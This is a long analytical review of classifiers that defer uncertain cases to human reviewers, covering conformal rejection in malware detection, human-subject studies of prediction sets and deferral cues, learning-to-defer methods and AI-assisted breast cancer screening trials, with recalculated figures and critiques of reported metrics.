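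The rejection rate suggests that the classifier would have labelled many of the rejected apps correctly. An average of 26.45 rejections a day over 48 months is about 38,600 apps. The whole five-year dataset contains only 26,387 malicious apps, so at least 12,200 of the rejected apps must have been benign. The classifier would have been wrong about all of these only if it had flagged every one as malware. Kan and colleagues, testing Drebin on an almost identical dataset, counted 3,201 such false alarms in 48 months.

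Kan's group also counted 13,251 malicious apps that the classifier missed, for a total of about 16,450 mistakes. If Barbero's classifier made a similar number of mistakes and the evaluator rejected all of them, 57% of the rejected predictions would have been correct. The true numbers will differ somewhat, since Kan's group used fewer features and the inductive evaluator had less training data.

The 2017 experiment had the same problem. In one comparison, Jordaney set thresholds at the first quartile of the p-values for correct predictions. The true and false positive rates among rejected apps were both zero, so the classifier had missed all the rejected malware but labelled the rejected benign apps correctly. The evaluator had therefore rejected 35% of the benign test apps, about 1,580, unnecessarily. In the thesis, Jordaney interprets the two zero rates as evidence that the evaluator rejected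 only mistakes.

### Why p-values did better than probabilities

Thresholds on the classifier's probabilities did much worse than thresholds on p-values in the 48-month test. With the inductive evaluator, probability thresholds made the F1 of accepted predictions slightly lower than with no rejection. Barbero and colleagues conclude that the statistical support from p-values justifies the extra computation. But if both scales rank the cases in each class in the same order, separate thresholds for each class can accept the same predictions on either scale.

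Jordaney's first-quartile comparison shows how a gap can appear anyway. It used the same 9,000 Marvin apps and the same predictions for both scales. The probabilities came from Platt scaling of the SVM's output. The counts below are calculated from the published rates and shown separately for each predicted label.

| Threshold on | "Benign" predictions accepted | "Malicious" predictions accepted |
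|---|---|---|
| P-values | 3,084 of 7,388 (170 wrong) | 1,612 of 1,612 (2 wrong) |
| Probabilities | 3,177 of 7,388 (174 wrong) | 346 of 1,612 (none wrong) |

The two scales did equally well on benign predictions, with about 5.5% of accepted predictions wrong on each. Nearly all the difference came from the malware predictions. The p-value threshold accepted every one, while the probability threshold rejected 1,266, of which 1,264 were correct. A lower probability threshold for malware would have accepted them too.

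The malware predictions also seem to have ranked similarly on the p-value and probability scales. When Jordaney raised the p-value threshold to the median, it accepted 346 correct malware predictions, exactly as many as the probability threshold accepted at the first quartile. Platt scaling should preserve the order of the SVM's scores, so the first quartile should mark the same point on both scales, but it didn't, and the thesis doesn't explain why.

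Moving the thresholds can change F1 a great deal without rejecting any more mistakes. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 apps, of which 100 are malicious. It labels 50 apps malicious, 10 of them wrongly, and misses 60 malicious apps, so it makes 70 mistakes. Here are two ways to reject 150 of its predictions, both using the same ranking within each class.

| | Reject only "benign" predictions | Reject both kinds |
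|---|---|---|
| "Benign" predictions rejected | 150 (48 wrong) | 120 (40 wrong) |
| "Malicious" predictions rejected | 0 | 30 (8 wrong) |
| Mistakes caught | 48 of 70 | 48 of 70 |
| Selective risk | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| F1 of accepted predictions | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| F1 of rejected predictions | 0 | 0.48 |

Both rules send the reviewer the same number of apps and the same number of mistakes. The first looks far better by F1 because it keeps all 40 correct malware detections among the accepted predictions.

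Something similar may have happened in the 48-month test. Thresholds that rejected only benign predictions would give an F1 of exactly zero on rejected apps every month, as the p-value thresholds did for two of the evaluators. Thresholds that also rejected correct malware predictions would give a higher F1, as the probability thresholds did. Barbero and colleagues don't report which thresholds their searches chose, so this is a guess.

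The published set-up contains other possible causes:

- The classifiers' predictions differed. Without rejection, the inductive evaluator's classifier had an AUT of 0.440 in the p-value runs and 0.405 in the probability runs, although the researchers used the same data split for both. The difference is too small to explain the whole gap, but it shows that more than the scale had changed.
- The probabilities may have ranked apps differently from the SVM's distances. Software often fits Platt scaling by cross-validation, which trains several SVMs on parts of the data. Averaging their probabilities can change the order.
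- The random search, which draws values evenly between 0 and 1, may have missed good probability thresholds. It stopped after 3,000 draws without improvement, and only about three of those would have landed above 0.999.
- The p-value thresholds may have come from different classifiers than the one under test, if the code followed the calibration loop in the published pseudocode.

A fair comparison would use the same trained classifier, scores and list of candidate cut-offs for both scales. Any remaining gap would have to come from a difference in how the two scales rank cases. The present evidence supports the thresholds that the p-value search found more than it supports p-values themselves.

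### Windows programs and PDFs

Barbero and colleagues also tested the inductive evaluator on two other kinds of file, with different classifiers. For Windows, they used 47,888 benign and 69,202 malicious programs from 2017. They trained an ensemble of decision trees on the first five months and tested it on the remaining seven. P-value thresholds again did better than probability thresholds, which rejected many correct predictions. In the sixth test month, when a large amount of unfamiliar malware arrived, the evaluator rejected more files and let through no additional errors.

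The Windows test was probably easier than the Android one. A program counted as malicious only if at least 40 antivirus products had flagged it, which excludes malware that most products miss. Malicious files also outnumbered benign ones. The researchers had no reliable estimate of how common Windows malware is, so they kept the original dataset's proportions and acknowledge that this may have biased the results.

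They used a tenth of the Windows training data to compare their evaluators with the original transductive design, which was too slow for the full datasets. The AUT of the F1 score over seven months was:

| | Transductive | Approximate transductive | Inductive | Cross-conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Accepted predictions | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
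| Rejected predictions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

The designs that need less computation did about as well as the original on accepted predictions. But the inductive evaluator's classifier was much weaker before rejection, because calibration used part of an already small training set. Its accepted predictions can reach 0.94 only if it rejects more of the difficult files and leaves them for someone else to classify.

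The PDF test used 181,792 benign and 7,163 malicious documents collected over five weeks in 2012. The features had been designed to resist drift, and the data changed little. Probability thresholds worked much better than they had on Android apps, but they rejected too few mistakes. P-value thresholds raised the F1 of accepted predictions to 1.0. Barbero and colleagues say the evaluator rejected almost only incorrect predictions, apart from a few correctly detected malicious files in two test periods. They call these periods months, but the data cover only five weeks, and Pendlebury's plots of the same experiment use days. Their claim about incorrect predictions again relies on F1, which doesn't measure how many benign documents the evaluator rejected.

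The PDF result suggests that an evaluator can be useful even when drift is not severe. It also fits the idea that p-values and probabilities differ less when the test data resemble the calibration data, because a poorly placed threshold then matters less.

### Comparisons with CP-Reject and DroidEvolver

CP-Reject, a method by Linusson et al. (2018), takes a batch of cases and accepts as many predictions as possible while keeping the expected number of errors below a limit. Like other conformal predictors, it chooses the label itself. Barbero and colleagues tested it on the first 24 months of their Android data and set it to reject 15% of each month's apps. F1 was similar for accepted predictions, rejected predictions and the two combined. They conclude that CP-Reject couldn't tell drifting apps from ordinary ones, and attribute this to its reliance on exchangeability.

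But similar F1 scores don't establish that. In the example above, the rule that rejects both kinds of prediction has an F1 of 0.62 on accepted apps and 0.48 on rejected ones, although the error rates are 2.6% and 32%. The F1 scores are closer than the error rates suggest because a higher share of malware raises F1, and 41% of the rejected apps are malicious, compared with 4% of the accepted ones. CP-Reject might therefore have sent many mistakes to reviewers even though its F1 scores made its rejections look random.

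The comparison also changed several things at once. CP-Reject used a random forest and a margin score, whereas the conformal evaluators used an SVM and its distances. CP-Reject had to reject exactly 15% every month, while the conformal evaluators could reject more as drift grew. CP-Reject is also designed to limit errors of all kinds, not to maximise F1. On the Windows files, it again did poorly at separating good predictions from bad ones, as measured by F1. It did much better on the PDFs, as one would expect if drift was the problem, but still worse than either p-value or probability thresholds.

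DroidEvolver (Xu et al., 2019) is an Android malware detector that updates itself without human labels. Five linear classifiers vote on each app. For each classifier, the system compares the app's score with the scores of past apps of the same class, which it keeps in a small, fixed-size store. This comparison is similar to a credibility calculation. If the result falls outside a set range, the system excludes that classifier from the vote. The remaining classifiers decide the label, which the system treats as true when it updates the excluded classifiers.

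Over the same 24 months, DroidEvolver's F1 was mediocre but stable until the last four months, when it fell sharply. In every month, it rejected more correct predictions than it kept. Barbero and colleagues suggest that its small store of past apps represented the wider population poorly. The classifiers then learned from wrong labels and produced more of them. This cycle is hard to escape without outside correction, which a human reviewer could supply. But DroidEvolver uses rejection only to decide which of its own classifiers to trust, so its failure is weak evidence of how well a similar score would choose cases for human review.

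## Experiments with people who review deferred cases

The F1 scores in the malware tests excluded rejected apps, so they don't measure how accurately reviewers would classify those apps. Reviewers make mistakes, get tired, run out of time and react to the information that comes with a case. Whether rejection makes a whole service more accurate depends on how accurately reviewers judge the rejected cases.

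Suppose a classifier is right on 93% of cases when it decides everything itself. With rejection, it accepts 80% of its predictions and is right on 98% of those, and reviewers decide the other 20%. Then

combined accuracy = 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × (reviewers' accuracy on deferred cases)

| Reviewers' accuracy on deferred cases | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98.4% |
| 95% | 97.4% |
| 73% | 93.0% |
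| 70% | 92.4% |

Reviewers who are right 70% of the time make the service slightly worse than the classifier alone. They break even at 73%, the classifier's own accuracy on the cases it rejects. Out of 100 cases, the classifier gets 93 right, with 78.4 of those among the 80 it accepts and 14.6 among the 20 it rejects. Reviewers therefore have to beat 73% on the cases that are hardest for the classifier, though they don't have to match its overall 93%. Their accuracy on ordinary cases may be a poor predictor of their accuracy on these.

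### What to tell reviewers about a deferral

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested what reviewers should be told about a deferred case. They recruited 198 people online to judge whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs that a classifier had deferred, 20 under each of four conditions. The last two figures below are calculated from the published averages.

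| Message shown with the photograph | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The classifier deferred | 61.9% |
| The classifier's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

Participants did better when they were told that the model had deferred, but worse when they were also shown the prediction it had withheld. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people concentrated harder when they knew a photograph was difficult. But each participant saw the deferral message on only half of the photographs, so it may have worked by making those stand out. In a real review queue every case has been deferred, and a message on all of them might help less.

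Seeing the prediction made people less accurate because they and the classifier tended to get the same photographs wrong. Without a prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the classifier got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. Correct predictions could therefore fix at most 33.7% of people's answers, while wrong predictions could mislead people on up to 50.5%. Showing the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points where it was right and lowered it by 8.7 where it was wrong.

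The researchers had picked the 80 photographs so that the classifier was wrong on exactly half. If the two effects stayed the same size at other error rates, showing the prediction would help if the classifier was right on more than 63% of deferred cases. It was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred, so the harm in practice would be under one point.

The same adjustment suggests that deferral itself may have helped little. On the real mixture of deferred photographs, people who saw no prediction would have been right about 60% of the time, barely more often than the classifier. Bondi's team had chosen the deferral thresholds using older labels from volunteers. Those volunteers were individually right on 96% of photographs, but most of those photographs were much easier than the deferred ones. The team doesn't expect the exact pattern of effects to carry over to other tasks or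 to experts, though two specialists who took the same test also did better when they knew about the deferral.

A service could also show its prediction only in some cases. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a large experiment by Noti and Chen (2023) on assessing defendants' risk before trial. Their system showed participants an algorithm's risk score only when it predicted that the score would be more accurate than the participant's first estimate. Participants made better predictions this way than when they always saw the score.

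### Showing people prediction sets

A service can show the reviewer a conformal prediction set instead of a single prediction. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues ran a preregistered randomised trial of this with 450 people, reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024). The tasks were to name an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, to pick the emotion in a Reddit comment, and to say what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. One group had no help, a second saw the classifier's three most probable labels, and a third saw conformal sets that contained the true label about as often as the top three did.

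People shown conformal sets were significantly more accurate on every task than people shown the top three labels. On the Reddit comments, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time, against 55.4%. The sets did not consistently make people faster. On two of the three tasks, the classifier alone was more accurate than the people using its output, scoring 67.2% on the Reddit comments.

People in the trial saw every case, including those a service would not have deferred. The prediction sets helped most when they contained a single label, but a service using the conformal reject rule would have accepted those predictions without a reviewer. People without help also did worse on the cases with larger sets, so here too the same cases were hard for both people and the classifier.

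*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) included more cases that a classifier should defer. The 600 participants each labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 labels. Most of the photographs had artificial blur, snow or frost. The table gives estimated accuracy on the altered photographs that were hard for the classifier, grouped by prediction set size.

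| What people saw | Sets of about 30 labels | Sets of about 91 labels |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| Top prediction with its softmax probability | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Top ten predictions with their probabilities | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Conformal prediction set | 45.1% | 51.1% |

The sets nearly doubled accuracy in one column and made no difference in the other. Each column covers only ten photographs, and people with no help did far better on the ten with larger sets, so the difference between the columns may come from the particular photographs. The top prediction was wrong for 19 of the 20, and people did worse with it than with no help, much as in the Serengeti experiment. On easy altered photographs, by contrast, people were more accurate with the top prediction (89.6%) than with the sets (79.5%).

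A service can also require the reviewer to choose from the prediction set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared this strict version with a lenient one that let people pick a label outside the set. The 2,751 participants sorted photographs into 16 classes. On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. The strict version gave higher accuracy than the lenient one throughout the competitive range of error rates, which suggests that people often picked a label outside the set when they should have chosen from it.

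Under the strict version, a reviewer who would have been right alone is bound to be wrong if the set omits the true label. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) presents a way to limit how often this happens, and reports that in data from two human studies, less of this harm meant lower accuracy. The strict version makes little sense for novelty rejection, since none of the sets contain the true label of a new malware family.

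None of these results transfers easily to a detector with two classes, because a deferred file's prediction set then contains either both labels or neither. The reviewer learns almost nothing from the set except that the detector deferred.

Several papers from 2025 used theory and simulation. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a person to use a prediction set is underdefined, because a set doesn't give the probability of each label. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extremes, an expert who always recognises the true label if the set includes it and a person who picks from the set at random, and so is right 20% of the time when a set of five labels includes the true one. Real reviewers presumably fall somewhere in between, and finding out where requires experiments.

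### How many cases reviewers can handle

Malware researchers sometimes assume that reviewers can label 80 files a day. Barbero and colleagues call this figure an "estimated labeling capacity" and credit Miller and colleagues. But Miller's group simulated its reviewers and did not measure how many files an analyst can label. It tried different daily budgets and found that detection improved little beyond about 80 reviews a day.

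That figure also depends on the size of the dataset. Miller's dataset averaged about 1,200 files a day, so 80 reviews covered roughly 7% of them. At a typical antivirus company, with 350,000 files a day, the same share would be more than 23,000 reviews. Miller and colleagues say that a larger pool of training data may need more reviews to get the full benefit.

Review time varies widely. At 30 seconds a file, an analyst could finish 80 files in 40 minutes. *Network-based Analysis and Classification of Malware using Behavioral Artifacts Ordering* (2019) reports that analysts at Verisign, an internet infrastructure company, spent more than ten hours on average on a previously unseen sample. At that rate, 80 files would take a hundred analysts a full working day. The Verisign analysts were describing how each sample worked, which takes longer than deciding whether it is harmful, but their samples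 were unfamiliar, like those that novelty rejection sends to reviewers.

More recent malware studies assume much less reviewing. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023) tests budgets of 50 to 400 labels a month, and *SEED* (2026) tests 50 to 250. By comparison, eighty a day would be about 2,400 a month, and Barbero's evaluators rejected about 26 apps a day on average, or 800 a month, twice the largest newer budget. The newer budgets are also researchers' choices, not measurements of what analysts can do.

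Miller's reviewers labelled training data instead of deciding deferred cases, so the best files to send them were those that would otherwise have been labelled wrongly. The system first labelled a file malicious if antivirus products had flagged it or its own detector had scored it very highly. It then sent reviewers the highest-scoring of the remaining files, which it would otherwise have labelled benign. At a 0.1% false positive rate, this system detected 17 percentage points more malware than one that sent reviewers the files closest to the decision boundary. A team that wants both better training data and fewer immediate mistakes may therefore need to divide its reviewers' time between two queues.

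Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, studied capacity in comment moderation, again with simulated reviewers. They trained classifiers to detect toxic comments in Wikipedia discussions, tested them on Wikipedia and on news sites, and sent between 0.1% and 20% of comments to moderators who were always right. With perfect reviewers,

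combined accuracy = classifier's accuracy + (share reviewed × review efficiency)

where review efficiency is the share of reviewed predictions that were wrong. In the opening example, this is 93% + 20% × 27% = 98.4%.

They compared two ways to fill the review queue, sending either the comments with the highest toxicity scores or those with scores closest to 0.5. Sending the uncertain comments gave better combined results for every classifier and at every review share, and it changed the results more than switching to a better classifier did. But the toxicity queue became more efficient when moderators reviewed a large share of comments, especially on news sites, because many of the classifier's mistakes were harmless comments labelled toxic.

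Unlike perfect reviewers, real ones can make a service less accurate. The standard classifier was right on 96.3% of the news comments. Suppose moderators reviewed 20% of the comments, including all the ones the classifier got wrong. If the moderators were right on 80% of what they reviewed, combined accuracy would be 96.0%, slightly lower than without review. Kivlichan and colleagues list tests with real moderators as future work.

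### Learning to defer

The rejection methods described so far decide from the classifier's side only. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, also estimates how likely the reviewer is to be right about each case. It is close to Chow's rule with a different expected cost of review for every case. Suppose a service has time to review one of these two files:

| | Classifier's chance of being right | Reviewer's chance of being right | Gain from review |
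|---|---|---|---|
| File A | 70% | 60% | −10 points |
| File B | 85% | 99% | +14 points |

A rule based on the classifier's uncertainty sends file A to human review, and average accuracy on the two files is 72.5%, lower than the 77.5% from reviewing neither. Learning to defer sends file B instead, for an average of 84.5%. File A might be a heavily disguised program that confuses both the classifier and people, and file B a program whose description makes its purpose obvious to a person.

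*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to build such a queue. Selective prediction uses the maximum softmax probability and ignores the reviewer. Compare Confidence trains a second model to predict human errors and subtracts that model's confidence from the classifier's. Realizable Surrogate trains the classifier and the deferral score together. The last two need examples that people, preferably the future reviewers, have already labelled. An antivirus company may have such examples for common malware, but not for families that don't exist yet.

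Most of these methods also assume that a reviewer's accuracy stays constant. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead models accuracy as rising at first, as the reviewer warms up, and then falling as the workload grows. The system may therefore send a difficult case to a fresh reviewer but leave it to the classifier late in a shift. The tests used simulated reviewers, so this pattern was an assumption based on psychological research.

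With several reviewers, the system can also choose whom to ask. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction to make this choice without training a separate deferral model. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) selects a group of experts for each case and assumes that their answers are independent, which can exaggerate the benefit of asking a group. If three reviewers are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 70% of the time when they all get the same cases wrong.

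### How the queue affects the reviewer

The choice of which cases to defer can change how accurate reviewers are. Pesenti and colleagues found that all three methods tend to defer classes that are rare in the training data. In a set of chest X-rays where 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung, the methods deferred 10% of images overall but 38% to 48% of those with the condition. In other tests, the researchers made one class rarer in training, and its share of the deferred cases rose from about half to about 90% on some datasets.

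They then asked 226 people, recruited online, to classify 150 photographs of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. All the photographs came from cases that Realizable Surrogate had deferred. One group saw equal numbers of each kind, one saw 90% smooth galaxies and one saw 10%. The photographs came from the same collection in every group, but people's accuracy on smooth galaxies was very different:

| Share of smooth galaxies in the queue | Accuracy on smooth galaxies |
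|---|---|
| 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 90% | 62% |

Accuracy on the other kind of galaxy also fell when that kind made up most of the queue. Because people did worst on the kind they saw most, they classified about 65% of photographs correctly in the unbalanced queues, compared with 75% in the balanced one.

Pesenti and colleagues think the participants expected a more even mixture. After giving the same answer many times in a row, a person may start to doubt it and switch, as students do when their answers on a multiple-choice test keep coming out as "B". In an analysis the team calls exploratory, switches in the unbalanced groups were correct less often after longer runs of identical answers. The participants also received no feedback, so they had no way to learn the real mixture.

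Earlier research on visual search found the opposite pattern: people missed rare targets, such as weapons in luggage. It's hard to say which effect would be stronger for malware analysts. If nine in ten deferred apps were harmless, analysts would flag too many harmless apps if they expected an even mixture, but would miss malware if they had grown used to seeing harmless apps. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that the queue may be uneven, or accounting for the effect in the deferral rule, but tested neither.

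## Deferral in breast screening and other services

Breast screening is a useful test of deferral because many mistakes come to light later. A missed cancer may cause symptoms before the woman's next appointment, in which case it is called an interval cancer, or the next round of screening may find it. Screening also involves a great deal of routine reading. In Germany, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague and may recall the woman for further tests. About six women in every 1,000 turn out to have cancer.

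### Decision referral

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated an approach called decision referral. Software gives each examination a score from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious), and two thresholds divide the scores into three groups:

- below the lower threshold, the software classifies the examination as normal;
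- above the upper threshold, the software classifies it as suspicious;
- between the two, a radiologist reads it without seeing the software's opinion.

An ICE based on class probabilities could make the same decisions, but its developers would choose the cut-offs differently. Leibig and colleagues chose a lower cut-off that 97% of the cancers in a validation set scored above, and an upper cut-off that 98% of the normal examinations scored below.

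The full dataset had 1.2 million examinations from eight German screening sites. The results below come from two sites that were not involved in developing the software. They cover 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations, weighted to match the proportions in ordinary screening.

| | Cancers detected | Normal examinations cleared | Examinations the software correctly settled as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
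| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, set to save the most reading | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, set to find the most cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The software was less accurate than a radiologist overall but more accurate on the examinations with extreme scores. Its lower overall accuracy came mostly from the examinations with intermediate scores, which the radiologists read.

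The comparison is with one radiologist, though, and German screening uses two. The screening programme had found all the cancers in the data, so double reading would find 100% of them by definition. The other radiologist had already caught the extra cancers that decision referral found. Leibig and colleagues left out interval cancers, so the simulation can't show how often the software would clear a cancer that both radiologists had missed. The software's maker, the Berlin company Vara, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

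A Norwegian simulation, *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, shows how more cancers are missed as software clears more examinations without a radiologist. It used 122,969 examinations that software had scored from 1 to 10. If the software had cleared every examination with a score of 5 or less, radiologists would have had half as many to read, and the share of women with a cancer found at screening would have fallen only from 0.61% to 0.60%. If it had cleared every examination with a score of 9 or less, that share would have fallen to 0.53%, and about one in eight of the cancers that radiologists had found would have been missed.

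### A separate measure of uncertainty

Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands used software that gave a probability of cancer and an estimate of its own uncertainty, because an overconfident network can give a wrong prediction an extreme score. The software made the decision, whether positive or negative, only if its uncertainty was low. Otherwise, two radiologists read the examination. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, a news page from the Radiological Society of North America, describes their test on 41,469 past examinations from Utrecht. They used data from half of the women to set the thresholds and data from the other half to test them.

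The researchers compared several uncertainty measures and chose the entropy of the mean cancer probability in the most suspicious region of the images. With only two classes, this measure may behave much like a pair of thresholds on that region's probability. Yumlembam and colleagues used the same measure for malware.

The software would have decided 38% of the examinations. Screening would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 under double reading, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 instead of 23.9. Of the roughly 77 cancers in the examinations that the software decided, it found 85.4% and the radiologists had found 88.9%, a difference of about three women.

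The uncertainty estimate picked out the harder cases. A cancer scored higher than a normal examination 96% of the time among certain results and 87% among uncertain ones. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, so they would have gained less from automation.

Software alone would have made 19% of the recall decisions. Verboom says most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggests that radiologists could also check the recalls the software makes. That would add little work, since there are only four or five such recalls per 1,000 examinations.

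### Comparing the software with the clinician

Neither of these rules asks whether the radiologist will do better on the cases that the software passes on. CoDoC, a system from researchers at Google and DeepMind, does. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, describe it as an addition to any finished diagnostic system, because it needs only that system's score:

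1. Collect past cases with the software's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis.
2. For each score, estimate how often the software was right and how often the clinicians were right.
3. Defer at the scores where the clinicians did better, after choosing how to weigh missed cancers against false alarms.

This is a simple form of learning to defer, and Dvijotham and colleagues prove that it is the best rule based on the score alone if the estimates in step 2 are correct. The estimates are hard to make when there are few cancers. Many pairs of thresholds can then look equally good on past cases, and some will do badly on new ones. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores to avoid this. Smoothing made almost no difference with large datasets but helped with small ones.

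The main test used the records of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. CoDoC deferred cases to the usual British process of two readers, with a third if needed.

| | Cancers detected | Women without cancer cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set for fewer recalls | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set for more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

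Double reading finds only 67.6% of cancers here because the total includes those that appeared in the three years after the scan, some of which may not have been visible at the time.

At the first CoDoC setting, recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, and human readings fell from an average of 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The abstract gives a 25% reduction in false positives, but the percentages in the table imply about 21%. For the second setting, Dvijotham and colleagues report higher sensitivity at "non-inferior" specificity, but their test allowed specificity to fall by up to five percentage points. Double reading wrongly flagged only 3.9% of healthy women, so the setting could have more than doubled false alarms and still passed. On the published figures, it would find about 14 more cancers and raise about 250 more false alarms.

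In an American dataset with different software, CoDoC reduced recalls from 159 to 88 per 1,000 while finding the same share of cancers as a single radiologist. That share, 96.7%, corresponds to 29 cancers out of 30, so missing one or two more would have changed the result noticeably. All these tests used old records, in settings that Google DeepMind (2023) calls "hypothetical", so no patient's care depended on CoDoC.

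### When deferral has nothing to add

CoDoC's developers also tested it on tuberculosis screening in Dhaka, Bangladesh, where a chest X-ray can help decide who needs a laboratory test. All 23,954 people in the data had received both an X-ray and a laboratory test, so it was known whether they had tuberculosis even if their X-rays looked healthy. Five companies' systems had scored the X-rays, and radiologists had read them independently.

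With three of the systems, deferring between a quarter and a third of the X-rays to a radiologist improved specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity. Deferral did not significantly improve results with the other two systems, which were the most accurate.

Dvijotham and colleagues checked whether a better deferral rule could have helped. They let CoDoC defer in up to ten separate ranges of the score and fitted these ranges to the test data, which no real service could do. Even then, the two best systems hardly improved. Their low-confidence predictions were apparently still about as good as a radiologist's opinion, so deferring did not help in any range of scores. A service can run this check on its own records before it hires reviewers, but the check covers only rules based on the score. A rule that used other information about the patient might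 still identify cases where the radiologist does better.

### The German implementation study

Vara's software went into routine use in a study called PRAIM. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

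The software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, and radiologists could see the tag in their list of cases. It classified another 1.5% as highly suspicious but did not show this at first. If the radiologist judged such an examination unsuspicious, the software displayed a warning and marked the suspicious region, and the radiologist could change the assessment or dismiss the warning. The software did not classify the remaining examinations. Radiologists read every examination and made every decision, so PRAIM tested decision referral only as advice.

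An examination counted in the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists used the software's viewer. Radiologists chose when to use it. Some used it for the examinations tagged as normal and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the old software had better tools for examining suspicious images. The researchers hadn't expected this, and it left the AI group with more of the easy cases. They dropped their original analysis and reweighted the data to compare examinations with similar readers and the same tag.

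| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, the detection rate was 17.6% higher with the software (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjustment more than doubled the difference in detection, and it changed the recall rate with the software from clearly higher to slightly lower than without it. Eisemann and colleagues ran several checks on the adjustment, including a placebo analysis that found almost no effect where there should have been none. These checks make the result more believable, but they can't exclude every difference between the examinations that radiologists chose to read with the software and those they chose to read without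 it.

It is also unclear how much the additional cancers matter. Of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that is confined to the milk ducts and may never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers was 7.8%, and its confidence interval included zero.

The warnings give more direct evidence that the software caught human mistakes. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them and changed their assessment after 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second radiologist might have spotted some of them independently. The outcome for the women whose warnings radiologists dismissed was not yet known.

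The normal tags show what would have happened if the software had decided alone. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women despite a normal tag, and 20 of them had cancer. Automation would have spared the other 1,885 women an unnecessary recall but missed these 20 cancers, which give a selective risk of about 1.3 per 10,000 among the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal. The true risk also includes any cancers the radiologists missed, but follow-up was too short to count them.

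Radiologists may also have looked less carefully at examinations tagged as normal. They spent a median of 16 seconds on these, compared with 30 seconds on examinations without a prediction. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software classified as normal, nearly twice the rate in the AI group. With so few cancers and no random assignment, the difference could be due to chance or another effect of the radiologists' choices, but it is what one would expect if the tag made them less attentive.

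Eisemann and colleagues calculated that automating all the normal results would have removed 56.7% of the reading and lowered recalls by 15.0% relative to the control group, with detection still 16.7% higher. This assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as before. But cancer would be about two and a half times as common in those examinations, and the galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues found that changing the mix of cases can change people's accuracy.

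### Trials reported in 2026

MASAI, a Swedish trial, avoided PRAIM's selection problem by randomly assigning 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* explains that the software sent low-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and also helped them look for cancers. At least one radiologist therefore read every examination. With AI support, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

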